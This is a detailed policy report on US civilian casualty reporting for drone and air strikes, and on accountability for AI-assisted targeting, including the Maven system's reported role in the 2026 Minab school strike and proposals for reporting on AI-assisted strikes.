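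*New York Times v. Department of Justice*, a suit by the newspaper and the ACLU, forced the release of the legal memo behind the killing of Anwar al-Awlaki, an American citizen and al-Qaeda propagandist who died in a CIA strike in Yemen in 2011. During the case, officials defended the killing in speeches and released a summary of the legal reasoning that NBC News had already obtained. In April 2014 an appeals court in New York ruled that the government could not publish its legal conclusions and keep the analysis behind them secret. The redacted memo became public that June. Hina Shamsi of the ACLU told senators that it had taken multiple lawsuits to obtain even redacted versions of the Obama and Trump rules on lethal force (Shamsi (2022), in *Statement of Hina Shamsi*).

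Both rulings depended on what officials had already said in public. Stanley has said in a court filing that Grok is part of Maven's work in Iran, so the Pentagon would struggle to refuse to confirm that it has records about it. It could still withhold their contents under Maven's exemption from freedom-of-information requests. The rulings also give agencies a reason to stay silent, because publicly mentioning a tool weakens their legal position.

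### The first official totals

On 1 July 2016 Obama signed Executive Order 13732. Section 3 required the Director of National Intelligence, who coordinates the US intelligence agencies, to publish a yearly report on military and CIA strikes outside "areas of active hostilities", a label that then covered Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria. The report had to give the number of strikes, the number of combatants and non-combatants killed, and general reasons for any difference between these figures and credible outside counts.

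The Office of the Director of National Intelligence published the first totals the same day, in its *Summary of Information Regarding U.S. Counterterrorism Strikes Outside Areas of Active Hostilities* (2016). By the government's count, 473 strikes between Obama's inauguration in January 2009 and the end of 2015 killed between 2,372 and 2,581 combatants and between 64 and 116 non-combatants. Groups that had tracked the strikes for years had counted far more civilian deaths. The table compares the official range with two of these groups' counts, from the Long War Journal's *US government releases data on ‘counterterrorism strikes outside areas of active hostilities’* (2016) and the Bureau of Investigative Journalism's *Obama drone casualty numbers a fraction of those recorded by the Bureau* (2016).

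| Who counted | Civilian deaths, January 2009 to December 2015 | Places covered | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| US government | 64 to 116 | Everywhere except Afghanistan, Iraq and Syria | Video, intercepts, informants, press and NGO reports |
| Long War Journal | 207 | Pakistan and Yemen | Mostly press reports |
| Bureau of Investigative Journalism | 380 to 801 | Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia | Press reports, leaked files, court papers, interviews in the field |

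The intelligence office acknowledged that outside estimates of civilian deaths ranged from just over 200 to just over 900. In *Questioning Obama's Drone Deaths Data*, Zenko (2016) averaged the main independent counts and reached 474 civilian deaths, but his figure also includes deaths from 50 strikes under George W. Bush and from the first half of 2016.

Those counting the strikes barely disagree about the number, since the Long War Journal had recorded about 470 in Pakistan and Yemen alone. Much of the dispute is about who the dead were. The government defines a non-combatant as someone whom international law forbids attacking, which excludes members of an armed group and anyone taking a direct part in the fighting. Analysts could infer membership from a man's work for the group or from whether he gave or carried out orders. The government might therefore count a driver as a combatant when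 a newspaper would count him as a civilian. Richard Armitage, a former deputy secretary of state, doubted that officials could tell the difference. "They could be insurgents, they could be cooks," he said of the dead in an interview that the Bureau quotes.

In May 2012 the *New York Times* reported that the administration in effect counted every military-age man in a strike zone as a combatant unless intelligence cleared him after his death. The intelligence office denied this in a footnote to the 2016 totals, and said its range for civilian deaths included people whom analysts lacked enough evidence to call combatants. Both accounts could be true if analysts needed little evidence to call someone a combatant. The CIA sometimes carried out "signature strikes", which targeted men for their behaviour without knowing their names, and leaked CIA records list some of the dead only as "other militants".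 Analysts could classify the people killed in such a strike based on the same behaviour that had justified it.

The government had video and intercepts that journalists lacked, and it warned that militants plant false stories in the local press. Journalists had accounts from relatives and witnesses, whom Pentagon investigators seldom interviewed, according to Shamsi's *Answers to Questions for the Record of The Senate Judiciary Committee* (2022). Officials who relied on their own records would tend to repeat any mistake that had led to a strike. The Senate committee's review of the CIA's figures had the same weakness.

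Different definitions may not explain the whole gap between the two civilian counts. If they did, the government and the Bureau would agree on the total number of dead. The Bureau calls the minimum totals strikingly similar, but its own is 2,753 and the official one is 2,436. The difference of 317 is almost the same as the difference of 316 between the two minimum civilian counts, which suggests that the government also missed some of the dead. The match may be a coincidence, because the Bureau's lowest total and lowest civilian count need not come from the same press reports.

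A few well-documented strikes test the government's figures more directly. In December 2009 a US strike on a camp in Yemen killed 41 civilians, half of them children, according to an investigation that the Bureau cites. Associated Press reporters who looked into ten strikes in Pakistan counted 56 civilian deaths. Together these eleven strikes would account for 97 civilian deaths, more than the government's lowest figure for all 473 strikes. Its highest figure would leave only 19 civilian deaths for the other 462. Some witnesses may have passed off militants as civilians, but even if a third of the 97 were militants, the remaining deaths would still reach the government's lowest figure.

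Outsiders could not compare the figures further because the government published no list of strikes. The Long War Journal wrote that reconciling the figures was impossible without examining each strike, and that either the low official figure or the high independent ones could be right.

The next report, the Office of the Director of National Intelligence's *Summary of 2016 Information Regarding United States Counterterrorism Strikes* (2017), came out on Obama's last full day in office. It gives 53 strikes, at least 431 combatant deaths and one non-combatant death. Purkiss (2017), writing for the Bureau, reported four to six civilian deaths in 49 strikes. The intelligence office nevertheless said it had found no discrepancy with credible outside reporting. Presumably its staff had judged the Bureau's cases not credible, but without a list, readers could not tell which cases they had rejected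 or why.

### The end of the totals

The intelligence office issued no further totals under the order. In May 2018 Human Rights First, an American advocacy group, noted that the report for 2017 had missed its deadline, and the Trump administration never released it. In March 2019 President Trump revoked section 3 of the order. The administration defended the change by saying that Congress already required a casualty report from the Pentagon. That requirement did not cover the CIA, as Shamsi told the senators.

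Congress tried to restore the totals through section 1723 of the defence act for fiscal year 2020, which required the intelligence director and the Secretary of Defense to report jointly each year until 2022. In April 2022 Shamsi said that no such report had become public and that the ACLU had no evidence officials had written one. A proposal to extend the requirement to 2027 never got a vote in the full House, according to Just Security's *Civilian Protection Gains Stagnate in FY24 House NDAA*, which called the joint report the only source of information on civilian deaths caused by agencies such as the CIA. If a commercial model helped the CIA choose a target today, the casualty reports the government still publishes would omit both the strike and the model.

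### The Pentagon's yearly casualty report

The surviving report is required by section 1057 of the defence act for fiscal year 2018. Congress passed the act on the same day in November 2017 that the *New York Times Magazine* published "The Uncounted", according to Just Security's *Congress Steps Up Accountability for Drones Strikes and Other Military Operations*. For the article, Azmat Khan and Anand Gopal visited the sites of nearly 150 air strikes in northern Iraq and found that about one in five coalition strikes had killed a civilian, more than 31 times the rate the coalition acknowledged.

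The law, reprinted in the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection With United States Military Operations* (2019), requires much more than Obama's order did. By 1 May each year, the Pentagon must list every operation that it has confirmed or reasonably suspects caused civilian casualties, with the operation's date, place and type and the number of dead and injured. It must publish the unclassified report when it sends it to Congress, unless the secretary certifies in writing that publication would threaten national security. Congress has since added requirements, which the Center for Civilians in Conflict's *Reference Guide* tracks year by year. Since December 2022 the report has had to give the legal authority for each strike, separate figures for men, women and children, and whether investigators interviewed witnesses or visited the site.

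The Pentagon has often published its civilian casualty reports late. Its report on 2022 appeared in April 2024, almost a year after it was due (The Nation, 2024). It did publish the reports due in 2025 and 2026. The 2025 report, the Department of Defense's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2025), lists two civilian deaths in 2024, one of them a child on a weapons range in Syria where there was no combat. The report due on 1 May 2026 reached Congress more than three months late. On 11 August two officials told the press that lawmakers had it, while a Pentagon spokesperson still promised to submit it "in the coming months", according to The Intercept's *Total Whitewash* (2026).

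That document, the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Casualties in Connection with United States Military Operations* (2026), lists 153 civilian deaths and 243 injuries in 2025, all from three air strikes in Yemen that April. The deadliest, on the port of Ras Isa, killed 80 people. Central Command was still assessing 15 other incidents in Yemen. Its civilian harm team had shrunk from ten people to one, according to The Intercept's sources. The Yemen Data Project, an independent monitor, counts at least 238 civilian deaths in the same campaign. A year earlier, the Pentagon had reported that it was assessing eight claims about strikes in Yemen in 2024, but the new report gives no outcome for them.

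The count of civilian deaths from the boat strikes also depends on how a civilian is defined. The Pentagon counted none and referred readers to its law-of-war manual for the difference between civilians and combatants. The Intercept puts the number killed in these strikes in 2025 at more than 120. If lawyers treat the people aboard as civilians, the year's total of civilian deaths rises from 153 to more than 270.

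The report omits some of the required detail. The Pentagon did not separate the 153 dead into men, women and children, and it gave the same stock statement of legal authority for all three strikes. The table lists 68 people killed and 47 injured in the strike near Saada, but the text below it reverses these figures. The total of 153 follows the table, and would be 132 if the text were right. According to the cost note, the report cost about $2,450 to prepare, the same as the year before, but the note still carries the previous year's date. The 2019 report, which listed more than 180 incidents in Iraq and Syria, cost about $37,400.

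The 2026 report does not mention AI, so readers cannot learn from it whether Maven, which US forces have used in Yemen, had any part in the three strikes. The next report, due on 1 May 2027, will cover Iran. Human Rights Watch (2026) expects a higher toll, and Senator Reed has demanded a separate account of the strike on the Minab school (Office of Senator Jack Reed, *Reed Statement on DOD Civilian Casualty Report*). In May, Admiral Cooper told senators that Central Command had one active civilian casualty investigation from the use of 13,629 munitions.

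### The Pentagon's casualty files

Yearly totals cannot be more accurate than the assessments they are based on. In December 2021 the *New York Times* published the Pentagon's assessments of the air war in Iraq and Syria. Khan had obtained them through requests that began in 2017 and through lawsuits against the Defense Department and Central Command. The files covered 1,311 reports of civilian casualties between September 2014 and January 2018, and the military had accepted 216 of them as credible.

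The records showed that investigators had visited a strike site once and interviewed witnesses or survivors twice. None contained a finding of wrongdoing or a disciplinary action. A second *Times* article showed that reviewers had dismissed some claims without doing the simple internet searches that would have supported them.

The files also undermined the official account of why civilians died. The military blamed mistaken identity for only about 4% of the cases it accepted. *Times* reporters who visited strike sites found that mistaken identity had played a major part in 17% of the incidents, which accounted for nearly a third of the civilian casualties. Vision models and intelligence summaries are more likely to cause or prevent this kind of error than any other. If internal reviewers rarely recognise it, a yearly report based on their findings will miss many of the errors that matter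 most for judging AI.

One file concerned a strike in Ramadi, Iraq, in November 2015. The crew had watched a man drag what they took for a heavy object into an Islamic State position. Reviewers of the footage later concluded that the object was a child, who died in the strike.

Pomper (2022), a former White House official, told the Senate in *Targeted Killing and the Rule of Law* that a series of such failures had come to light only because of journalists. According to Just Security, the press coverage led the Pentagon to adopt a plan in 2022 for reducing civilian harm, and Congress then expanded the yearly report. Just Security's *Incremental Progress on Civilian Harm in the FY2023 National Defense Bill* notes that Congress left out a proposal to make the Pentagon explain how it decides whether someone killed was a civilian. That explanation would address much of the dispute over the drone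 figures.

### Dutch and British reporting

American allies in the same air war had no equivalent of section 1057. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, in northern Iraq. The explosives stored there blew up the surrounding district and killed at least 70 civilians. Three weeks later the defence minister, Jeanine Hennis-Plasschaert, told parliament that she knew of no civilian casualties from Dutch strikes, although her ministry had already heard from the Americans that civilians had probably died. The Dutch public learned of their country's role from the newspaper NRC and the broadcaster NOS in October 2019.

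The government then acknowledged Hawija and a second case, a strike on a house in Mosul that killed four members of a family, and later compensated the survivor. An official commission reported in January 2025 that the ministry had failed to inform parliament properly and had relied heavily on allied intelligence. Weeks later, the ministry admitted it had found footage of the Hawija bombing that it had described as lost. Dutch planners were in much the same position as an ally that strikes a target proposed by American software and cannot examine how the software selected it.

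Coalition policy made such silence easier. According to the Department of Defense, the coalition treated every civilian death as the joint result of its members' actions, because people from several countries took part in each strike. That was a fair description of the strikes, but it let each government leave the others to account for the deaths. An army using AI could avoid accountability in a similar way by attributing a strike to "the targeting process" without naming the model, the integrator or the command.

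The United Kingdom has acknowledged killing one civilian in its strikes on Islamic State, a motorcyclist who rode into the path of a missile in eastern Syria in March 2018. By early 2019 the Ministry of Defence had estimated that British strikes had killed or injured 4,315 enemy fighters. The Pentagon, fighting the same enemy in the same cities, had by then accepted about 793 civilian deaths in Iraq and Syria for 2017 alone. The Americans flew most of the strikes, but far fewer than 793 times as many as Britain. In 2023 the *Guardian* and Airwars identified six strikes in Mosul, probably British, that they believed had killed 26 civilians.

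The British figure most likely reflects a stricter standard of proof. The Pentagon accepts a case if civilian casualties are more likely than not, whereas Airwars has long complained that the British ministry demands something closer to certainty. An official statement that no civilian died because of an AI error would have the same weakness unless the government also published its standard of proof and the number of cases it had examined.

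### What a yearly report on AI-assisted strikes could contain

Congress could add AI to the section 1057 report and extend the report to the intelligence agencies. The part of American practice most worth copying is the report's list of incidents. During the war against Islamic State, Central Command published such lists every month. They gave the date and place of each reported incident, who had reported it and whether the military found the report credible. For credible cases, they often gave the target and how civilians were harmed. U.S. Africa Command (2024) has published similar findings every quarter.

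| Subject | What the government could publish | What it could keep secret |
|---|---|---|
| Systems | Vendor, integrator and model; its job, such as summarising reports; the months in which forces used it | Sensors, instructions to the model, detection thresholds |
| Strikes | Number per command each quarter, and the share to which AI contributed materially | Coordinates, units, operations still under way |
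| Human review | Share of AI proposals that staff rejected; median review time | Names of staff, individual logs |
| Civilian harm | Each incident, with deaths, injuries, and whether AI contributed; claims dismissed or still open | Intelligence sources |
| Errors | Cause, such as old data or mistaken identity, and whether the fault is fixed | How an enemy could reproduce the fault |

The entry for the hypothetical clinic strike would be one line giving the date, the town, the dead and injured, "AI contributed: yes", "cause: search tool left out the dates of reports" and "tool corrected". It would not help a militia avoid the next strike, but readers in another country that had bought the same tool would know to check theirs.

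Incident lists let outsiders find mistakes. Readers can spot the swapped figures for Saada because the Pentagon published that strike separately. They could not have found the same error in the Obama administration's combined estimate of 64 to 116 deaths. The lists should include dismissed claims. In its report on 2022, the Pentagon gave no dates or places for 14 rejected claims in Iraq and Syria. Twelve had come from Airwars, which had to ask Central Command which cases they were.

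Reporting that two strikes took place in one country in a quarter could reveal an operation. Statistical offices handle the same problem of small numbers in census tables by merging small groups or printing "fewer than ten", and the 2016 drone totals avoided it by naming no countries. Covert strikes could go into a worldwide total, as they did in 2016, and a delay of several months would protect operations still under way.

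The 2026 report added eight deaths from a January 2018 raid in Iraq, so a yearly AI report would also have to revise old entries, even years later. General lessons could go into the Department of War's *Annual Report on Civilian Protection Center of Excellence* (2026), which the law already requires the Pentagon to publish. The centre is the Pentagon's main office for preventing civilian casualties, but its staff fell from 40 to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026).

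### What publication might damage

Officials have serious arguments against such a report. Foreign intelligence services collect facts that look harmless and combine them, and American courts have long accepted this "mosaic" argument as a reason to defer to agencies. Suppose the number of AI-assisted strikes in one region tripled in the quarter when a new model arrived, and the error findings for that quarter mentioned vehicles under netting. An enemy could work out that it should buy netting. Commercial AI also adds a danger that bombs do not, because a rival may be able to rent the public version of the same model and practise deceiving it. A weakness found this way might exist in every command that runs the software. Some foreign governments tolerate American strikes only as long as nobody has to admit to them. Officers who expect their findings to be published may also write blander ones.

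The history of the drone programme gives some support to this case, but not much. No official has publicly identified an operation that failed because of the 2016 totals or the al-Awlaki memo. When the Trump administration ended the totals, its spokesman objected to the administrative burden, calling the requirement superfluous and a distraction for intelligence staff. The government had good reason to mention any damage, though the loss of an informant might itself be secret. Publication did not stop the strikes, and their number rose dramatically under Trump, according to Shamsi. Disclosure also cannot explain the decline in Pakistan, because the CIA had cut its strikes there from their 2010 peak to about a dozen in 2015, before the first totals came out.

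The monthly lists are a harder test because they gave dates and places while the coalition was still fighting, and it took Mosul and Raqqa during that period. Secrecy also did some damage. After the Kabul strike of August 2021, as Shamsi told the senators, the government falsely claimed for 19 days that it had hit Islamic State operatives, and the family has had to live with that accusation in Afghanistan.

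But these disclosures covered counts, places and legal reasoning. None revealed a technical weakness, such as a vision model's trouble with netting, so they don't show that publishing one would be safe, and the table leaves such information classified.

### Why totals would not show whether AI made strikes more accurate

The Pentagon's count of civilian deaths rose from two in 2024 to 153 in 2025. The obvious cause is the air campaign the United States fought in Yemen, rather than the growing use of AI in targeting over the same period. In the war against Islamic State, the count for Iraq and Syria fell from about 793 in 2017 to 42 in 2018 because the battles for Mosul and Raqqa had ended. A single strike can also account for much of a total. Savage (2017), in *U.S. counterterrorism airstrikes away from combat zones killed just one civilian*, pointed out that one strike on a gathering in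 Somalia killed about 150 people, more than a third of all deaths in the official figures for 2016.

Even the number of civilian deaths per strike can be misleading if the mix of targets changes. In a hypothetical example, an army strikes 1,000 targets in a year without AI and 1,000 in a year with it.

| | Isolated military sites | Buildings in towns | All strikes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without AI | 900 strikes, 9 harm civilians (1%) | 100 strikes, 20 harm civilians (20%) | 29 in 1,000 (2.9%) |
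| With AI | 500 strikes, 4 harm civilians (0.8%) | 500 strikes, 80 harm civilians (16%) | 84 in 1,000 (8.4%) |

Strikes became safer in both settings, but the overall civilian death rate almost tripled because a larger share of strikes fell on towns. A vendor would cite the improvement and a critic the overall increase, both accurately. If the software made it possible to find 400 more targets in towns, the extra deaths are also one of its effects. The overall rate can also fall without any gain in accuracy if software fills the target list with remote sites.

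Officials can change how they count civilian deaths at the same time as they change how they choose targets. The Intercept reported in July 2026 that the Pentagon was developing an AI assistant to speed up civilian harm assessments. If the assistant rejected more claims than human reviewers had, reported civilian harm would fall even if the strikes had not changed.

A fair comparison would match AI-assisted strikes with unassisted ones of the same kind, in similar places and under similar time pressure. Investigators would have to pick strikes at random and examine each one whether or not anybody had complained, as Khan and Gopal did when they went from site to site in Iraq. They would need more strikes if harm is rare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 20% to 10% in the share of strikes that cause harm, they would need about 200 strikes in each group. For a fall from 2% to 1%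 they would need about 2,300, and only a war the size of the one in Iran would involve that many. It would therefore make sense to start with towns, where harm is more frequent and more people are at risk.

Unassisted strikes may be hard to find now that every regional command has Maven. The Pentagon could instead take the original evidence from past strikes whose outcomes are now known, mix confirmed mistakes with sound targets, and have some teams judge the cases with the model and others without it. It could then compare how many of the mistakes each group caught and how many sound targets each wrongly rejected. The Pentagon already holds suitable cases in its files on Iraq and Syria, though it would have to leave out the famous ones, since a language model's training data might include news reports about them.

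## Investigating a strike afterwards

The reviews of individual strikes used to compile the yearly casualty report are also the best chance to learn what a model contributed to a killing, if the command kept the necessary records.

### From damage assessment to condolence payment

The first step is battle damage assessment, which examines the target. In the first two phases, analysts check whether the weapon hit and damaged what the crew was aiming at. In the third, analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency (DIA), review all the relevant imagery and other intelligence to determine what happened and how the strike affected the wider campaign, according to Cohen's *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*. In the early phases, analysts take the target's identity from the file, which is why the strike on the imaginary clinic was recorded as "headquarters destroyed".

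Reports of dead civilians go through a separate process. They can come from a pilot, a relative, a newspaper or a monitoring group. Under Department of Defense Instruction 3000.17, staff first review only whether American forces could have had any part in the incident. If so, they carry out a civilian harm assessment to determine whether it is more likely than not that the operation harmed civilians. The military calls a report that meets this standard "credible". Commands have often filed reports as "not credible" when they merely lacked the information to decide. In early March 2026, AP (2026) treated the existence of an assessment as a sign that an American missile had hit the school in Minab, because the military starts one only after finding that US forces may be to blame.

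An assessment establishes whether civilians were harmed, but seldom why. To find out why, a commander orders a command investigation, usually under Army Regulation 15-6. The commander appoints an officer, who should outrank the people being investigated, and sets the questions and a deadline. The officer takes statements, collects logs and video, and writes findings and recommendations, which the same commander can approve, change or reject. The process doesn't require anyone to examine the software that supplied the facts, although the commander can add that to the questions.

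The command has wide discretion after an investigation. No statute requires it to publish the investigation, and outsiders have often had to sue to get a redacted copy. The command can counsel, reprimand or remove people, or send a suspected crime to a court-martial. Families have no right to compensation, because the Foreign Claims Act covers accidents such as a collision with an army lorry but excludes combat. The military can instead make an ex gratia payment, which expresses condolence without admitting fault. Congress allowed up to $3 million a year for these payments, but the Pentagon made none in 2020.

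### Kunduz and Kabul

The gunship crew that destroyed the hospital in Kunduz on 3 October 2015 was looking for an intelligence headquarters that the Taliban had seized. The aircraft had taken off early, without a full briefing and without the list of protected sites, which included the hospital. When the crew entered the target's coordinates, the sensors pointed at an open field, because the plane had moved well off its planned orbit to avoid a missile threat. The crew then picked a large building nearby that matched a verbal description of the target. Once the plane was back on its orbit, the targeting system pointed at the right building, but the crew still relied on the description. A minute before firing, the crew radioed the hospital's coordinates to its own headquarters, where staff had the list of protected sites but did not check the coordinates against it.

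In April 2016 Central Command released a redacted investigation report of more than 3,000 pages. The investigators found that some of those involved had broken the rules of engagement and the law of armed conflict, but the military said this was not a war crime because nobody had known the building was a hospital. Sixteen people received administrative penalties, such as reprimands and removal from command, and none stood trial. The military paid $6,000 for each person killed and $3,000 for each person injured. Médecins Sans Frontières, which ran the hospital, wanted an independent inquiry and never got one. Still, the published record is detailed enough to show that a simple program comparing coordinates with the protected list would have raised an alarm, and that at one point the crew trusted the machine too little.

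The public learned much less from the review of the Kabul drone strike of 29 August 2021. Analysts had a tip that the Islamic State would use a white Toyota Corolla to attack the airport. They followed one for about eight hours and mistook its driver's errands for preparations for the attack. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group, and the suspected explosives were probably water containers. The missile killed him and nine members of his family, seven of them children. Three days later, General Mark Milley, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs, called the strike "righteous".

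After newspaper reporters identified Ahmadi and the Pentagon conceded the mistake, the Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the case from outside the chain of command. He found no violation of law and blamed errors in execution, poor communication and confirmation bias. A child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. Said's report stayed classified, and Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice to punish nobody. The Pentagon promised the family condolence payments and help with leaving Afghanistan. In January 2023 the *New York Times* obtained part of an earlier Central Command inquiry through a lawsuit. The documents showed that analysts had suspected civilian deaths within minutes and had concluded within three hours that at least three children were dead.

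Said's diagnosis also applies to AI. Those analysts' notes mixed suspicion with fact, and a language model asked to summarise them would probably have presented both in the same confident prose.

### The 2022 plan and the cuts since 2025

Austin approved the Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response Action Plan in August 2022. It called for about 150 staff, including those in assessment cells at the regional commands and in a Civilian Protection Center of Excellence that would gather lessons. Some staff would study the civilian surroundings of likely targets before a strike. Others would challenge a targeting team's conclusions, as Said had recommended. In December 2023, Instruction 3000.17 turned much of the plan into standing rules, including a duty to consider how to respond to victims' families.

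In March 2025, two months into the second Trump administration, American newspapers reported that the Pentagon planned to close both the centre and the policy office for this work. Congress had created the centre by law, so the department could not abolish it, but it could move the staff elsewhere. According to a House letter of 8 October 2026, published by Representative Crow's office (2026), the centre has seven staff, down from more than thirty. The Intercept had earlier counted nine. Central Command, which is fighting the war in Iran, still has only one full-time specialist.

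The instruction's terms are still in use, although the workforce that carried it out has shrunk. In October, House members asked how many initial reviews, harm assessments and 15-6 investigations the Pentagon had started and finished since the war began.

### The school in Minab

At about 10:45 a.m. on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) attributed the time to the provincial governor. The school stood next to a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, which answers to Iran's supreme leader. Satellite pictures showed at least seven explosions along a line of about 325 metres that included the school, according to The Business Standard's *Bombed Iranian girls' school had vivid website and yearslong online presence*. A video showed an American Tomahawk cruise missile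 coming down on buildings nearby.

Sources disagree on how many people died. A UN fact-finding mission reported 157 dead, including 123 children, and a separate UN document from July gave a figure of at least 168, according to the news site EconoTimes (*Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike*, 2026). Iranian officials put the toll at more than 175 children and teachers (Stewart and Ali, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*, Reuters, 2026). Iranian state media, as quoted by Cohen, reported 182 dead, made up of 168 children and 14 adults. In a July letter published by Senator Schiff's office (2026), American senators cited press figures of at least 175 dead, including about 120 children. They wrote that this would make the strike the US military's largest civilian casualty incident since 1991, when American bombs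 killed more than 400 people in a shelter in Iraq. The number 168 appears both as a total and as the number of children, so someone may have mislabeled it. The UN mission's figure is the safest to use because it is the only one from an outside inquiry with a published report.

Within a week, the first two phases of the military's damage assessment had indicated that the United States was responsible, Cohen's sources said. According to an early assessment described in CBS News' *Iran says a girls' school was hit by a deadly air strike*, American forces were "likely" responsible but had not meant to hit a school, and might have relied on outdated intelligence. Two sources told the broadcaster that Israel's military was not operating in the area. By 11 March, when Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, wrote of a "targeting error", the general account was that American planners had believed the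 building belonged to a Revolutionary Guard naval base.

The administration conceded none of this in public. Hegseth said that the matter was under investigation. On 9 March Trump suggested that Iran might have Tomahawks, a claim for which no official has offered evidence, and on 24 June he said, "I don't think it was us." The next week AP (2026), which had reconstructed the morning from video, open sources and interviews, noted that more than 120 days had passed without a final accounting. An American official told AP that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been hit.

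An officer from outside Central Command ran the formal investigation, which the Pentagon announced in March, and submitted a report in April. The public knows the report's contents only through leaks. According to one leak, repeated in the senators' letter of 13 July, an analyst noted in 2019 that the site seemed to have changed from a naval facility into a school, but entered the remark in a digital tool that had no connection to the authoritative targeting database. Analysts looked at the site several more times in later years, but nobody updated the database. If this account is right, the error had gone uncorrected for almost seven years when the missiles landed.

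The error also followed warnings. Sources told CNN in July that senior commanders had bypassed alerts about severely outdated intelligence on potential targets in Iran, for "expediency", in the rush to supply targets for the start of the war. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) adds, from the same reporting, that the alerts were part of the Pentagon's own target-development platform and repeatedly called for fresh checks.

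The third phase of the damage assessment had not begun by early July. Cohen's sources called this unprecedented for such a prominent strike, and linked it to a third-phase DIA assessment a year earlier that contradicted Trump's claim that American bombs had "obliterated" Iran's nuclear programme. The agency's director, General Jeffrey Kruse, later lost his job. An unnamed American official instead said that the formal investigation replaced the third phase, that the two could not run together, and that the report needed more work because the failures went back years. The last point is plausible given the 2019 note. The claim that the two could not run together is harder to accept, because the third phase mostly involves examining imagery and would have given the investigating officer more evidence.

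Twenty-five senators, all from outside the president's party, asked for four things by 20 July: the finished, unredacted report, a public version, a plan to prevent a repetition, and a briefing. The Pentagon told reporters that the investigation was ongoing. It had told House members much the same after their letter of 12 March, promising to share the results "once it is completed". Trump told Fox News in July, "I don't think there can be a conclusive report."

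In September the UN mission published its conclusion that there were reasonable grounds to believe the United States had committed a war crime in Minab. According to Anzalone's *UN Report* (2026), it rejected the idea that missiles meant for the neighbouring base had hit the school by accident. The mission also accused Tehran of crimes against humanity in the same work, according to AP's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes*. Its finding on Minab is partly compatible with the leaked American account, because planners who believed the building was part of the base would have aimed at it deliberately. The accounts differ on what those planners knew or chose not to check, and the bypassed alerts are the most important evidence on that question. CNN's *Iranian president will talk about a deadly school strike* (2026) reported that, while Washington stayed silent, Iran's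 president, Masoud Pezeshkian, announced he would talk about the dead children in his address to the UN General Assembly.

Bloomberg's account of the internal findings, summarised by EconoTimes, is the fullest and cites people involved in the review. Military records still labelled the school as a Revolutionary Guard facility, and the Maven Smart System included it among the sites recommended for attack on the first day. Some Central Command staff trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Civilian-harm specialists had not assessed the site before the strike, which Bloomberg linked to the staff cuts and to decisions about the team's role.

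On 15 October Bloomberg reported that senior officials planned to hold the findings back until after the November elections. House members had asked for a publication date by 26 October. In early December, a month after the vote, there was still no sign of an official release. On 6 December *Minab school massacre lawsuit sparks call for justice* (2026), from the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, reported a lawsuit over the strike. An American court would probably dismiss such a case, as one dismissed the Yemeni relatives' suit in 2017.

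### What is known about AI in the Minab strike

There is no official account of whether AI played a role in the Minab school strike. Central Command declined to comment on the question in March, citing the investigation, and has not addressed it since. The same month, The New York Times (2026) reported that investigators were examining whether AI models or other data-processing tools were to blame. It also reported that Claude "does not directly create targets" but works with Maven to identify points of interest. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) quotes a Ukrainian drone developer who saw the strike as an example of a familiar danger of semi-autonomous warfare, but he was commenting as an outsider.

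The claim that Maven recommended the school rests on Bloomberg's unnamed sources, who were close to the review and whose account fits the other leaks about the old database. David Petraeus, a retired general and former CIA director, said in October that AI had helped with the targeting and that he believed a person had made the final decision. He holds no post in the inquiry, so this was his assessment rather than a disclosure.

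Even if every leak is accurate, "Maven recommended the site" could describe very different events. Maven might have sorted an existing list of Iranian military sites by priority, which a spreadsheet could do. A vision model might have marked the compound in a new satellite image. A language model might have written a paragraph about a naval base from old reports. No public evidence shows which of these happened, or that Claude or any other language model handled the file. According to the leaks, the original mistake was a label that people had failed to correct, and the software passed it on to officers who trusted the result.

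### What an AI-specific review would add

A normal investigation could end with the outdated label and the commanders who skipped the warnings, and both matter more than the software if the leaks are accurate. But the label had been wrong for years without leading to any deaths, and an investigation that ended there would not explain how the school became one of the targets for the first morning of the war.

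The school's history inside Maven would show how the software contributed to its selection as a target. An investigator would want to know when the school first entered a target list, which person or program put it there, and where it ranked on 27 February. If planners had listed it long before they had Maven, the software might only have moved it up the list. The investigator could then rank the same sites by the older method to see whether the school would still have made the first day's list. If a model first proposed the school, nobody may have judged it a worthwhile target before then.

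Stale data is a subtler problem because the platform apparently did display a warning. Investigators would need to know whether the warning appeared on the same screen as the recommendation, who dismissed it, and how many other warnings that person dismissed in the same hour. A language model with access to both the database and the tool holding the 2019 note might have detected that the database listed the site as a naval facility while the note listed it as a school. It might also have found the school's website, which had been online for years. Investigators can test this by giving a model the material that existed before the strike and counting how often it flags the conflict.

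Investigators would also have to count false alarms. Suppose that 5 of 1,000 targets are really civilian sites, and that the model flags nearly all of them but also flags 40% of the military ones. Officers would then see about 400 false alarms and about five correct ones, and would soon learn to dismiss the alerts without checking them. A similar problem may help explain why commanders in a hurry bypassed the alerts about Iran, although no one has published how many alerts there were.

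Checking other targets is the most urgent part of such a review, and the part that a single-incident investigation handles worst. Cohen's sources described commanders who approved several strikes despite the warnings, including the one that hit the school. If Maven stores the date of each target's last check, staff could list every approved target with an old date within minutes. If there were 200, and comparing each with recent imagery took half an hour, a dozen analysts could finish in a little over eight hours. Someone may have done this in March. But Cohen's sources said that Central Command had "locked down" what the interviews revealed, so only a handful of officers could see it, while commanders were still choosing targets in Iran.

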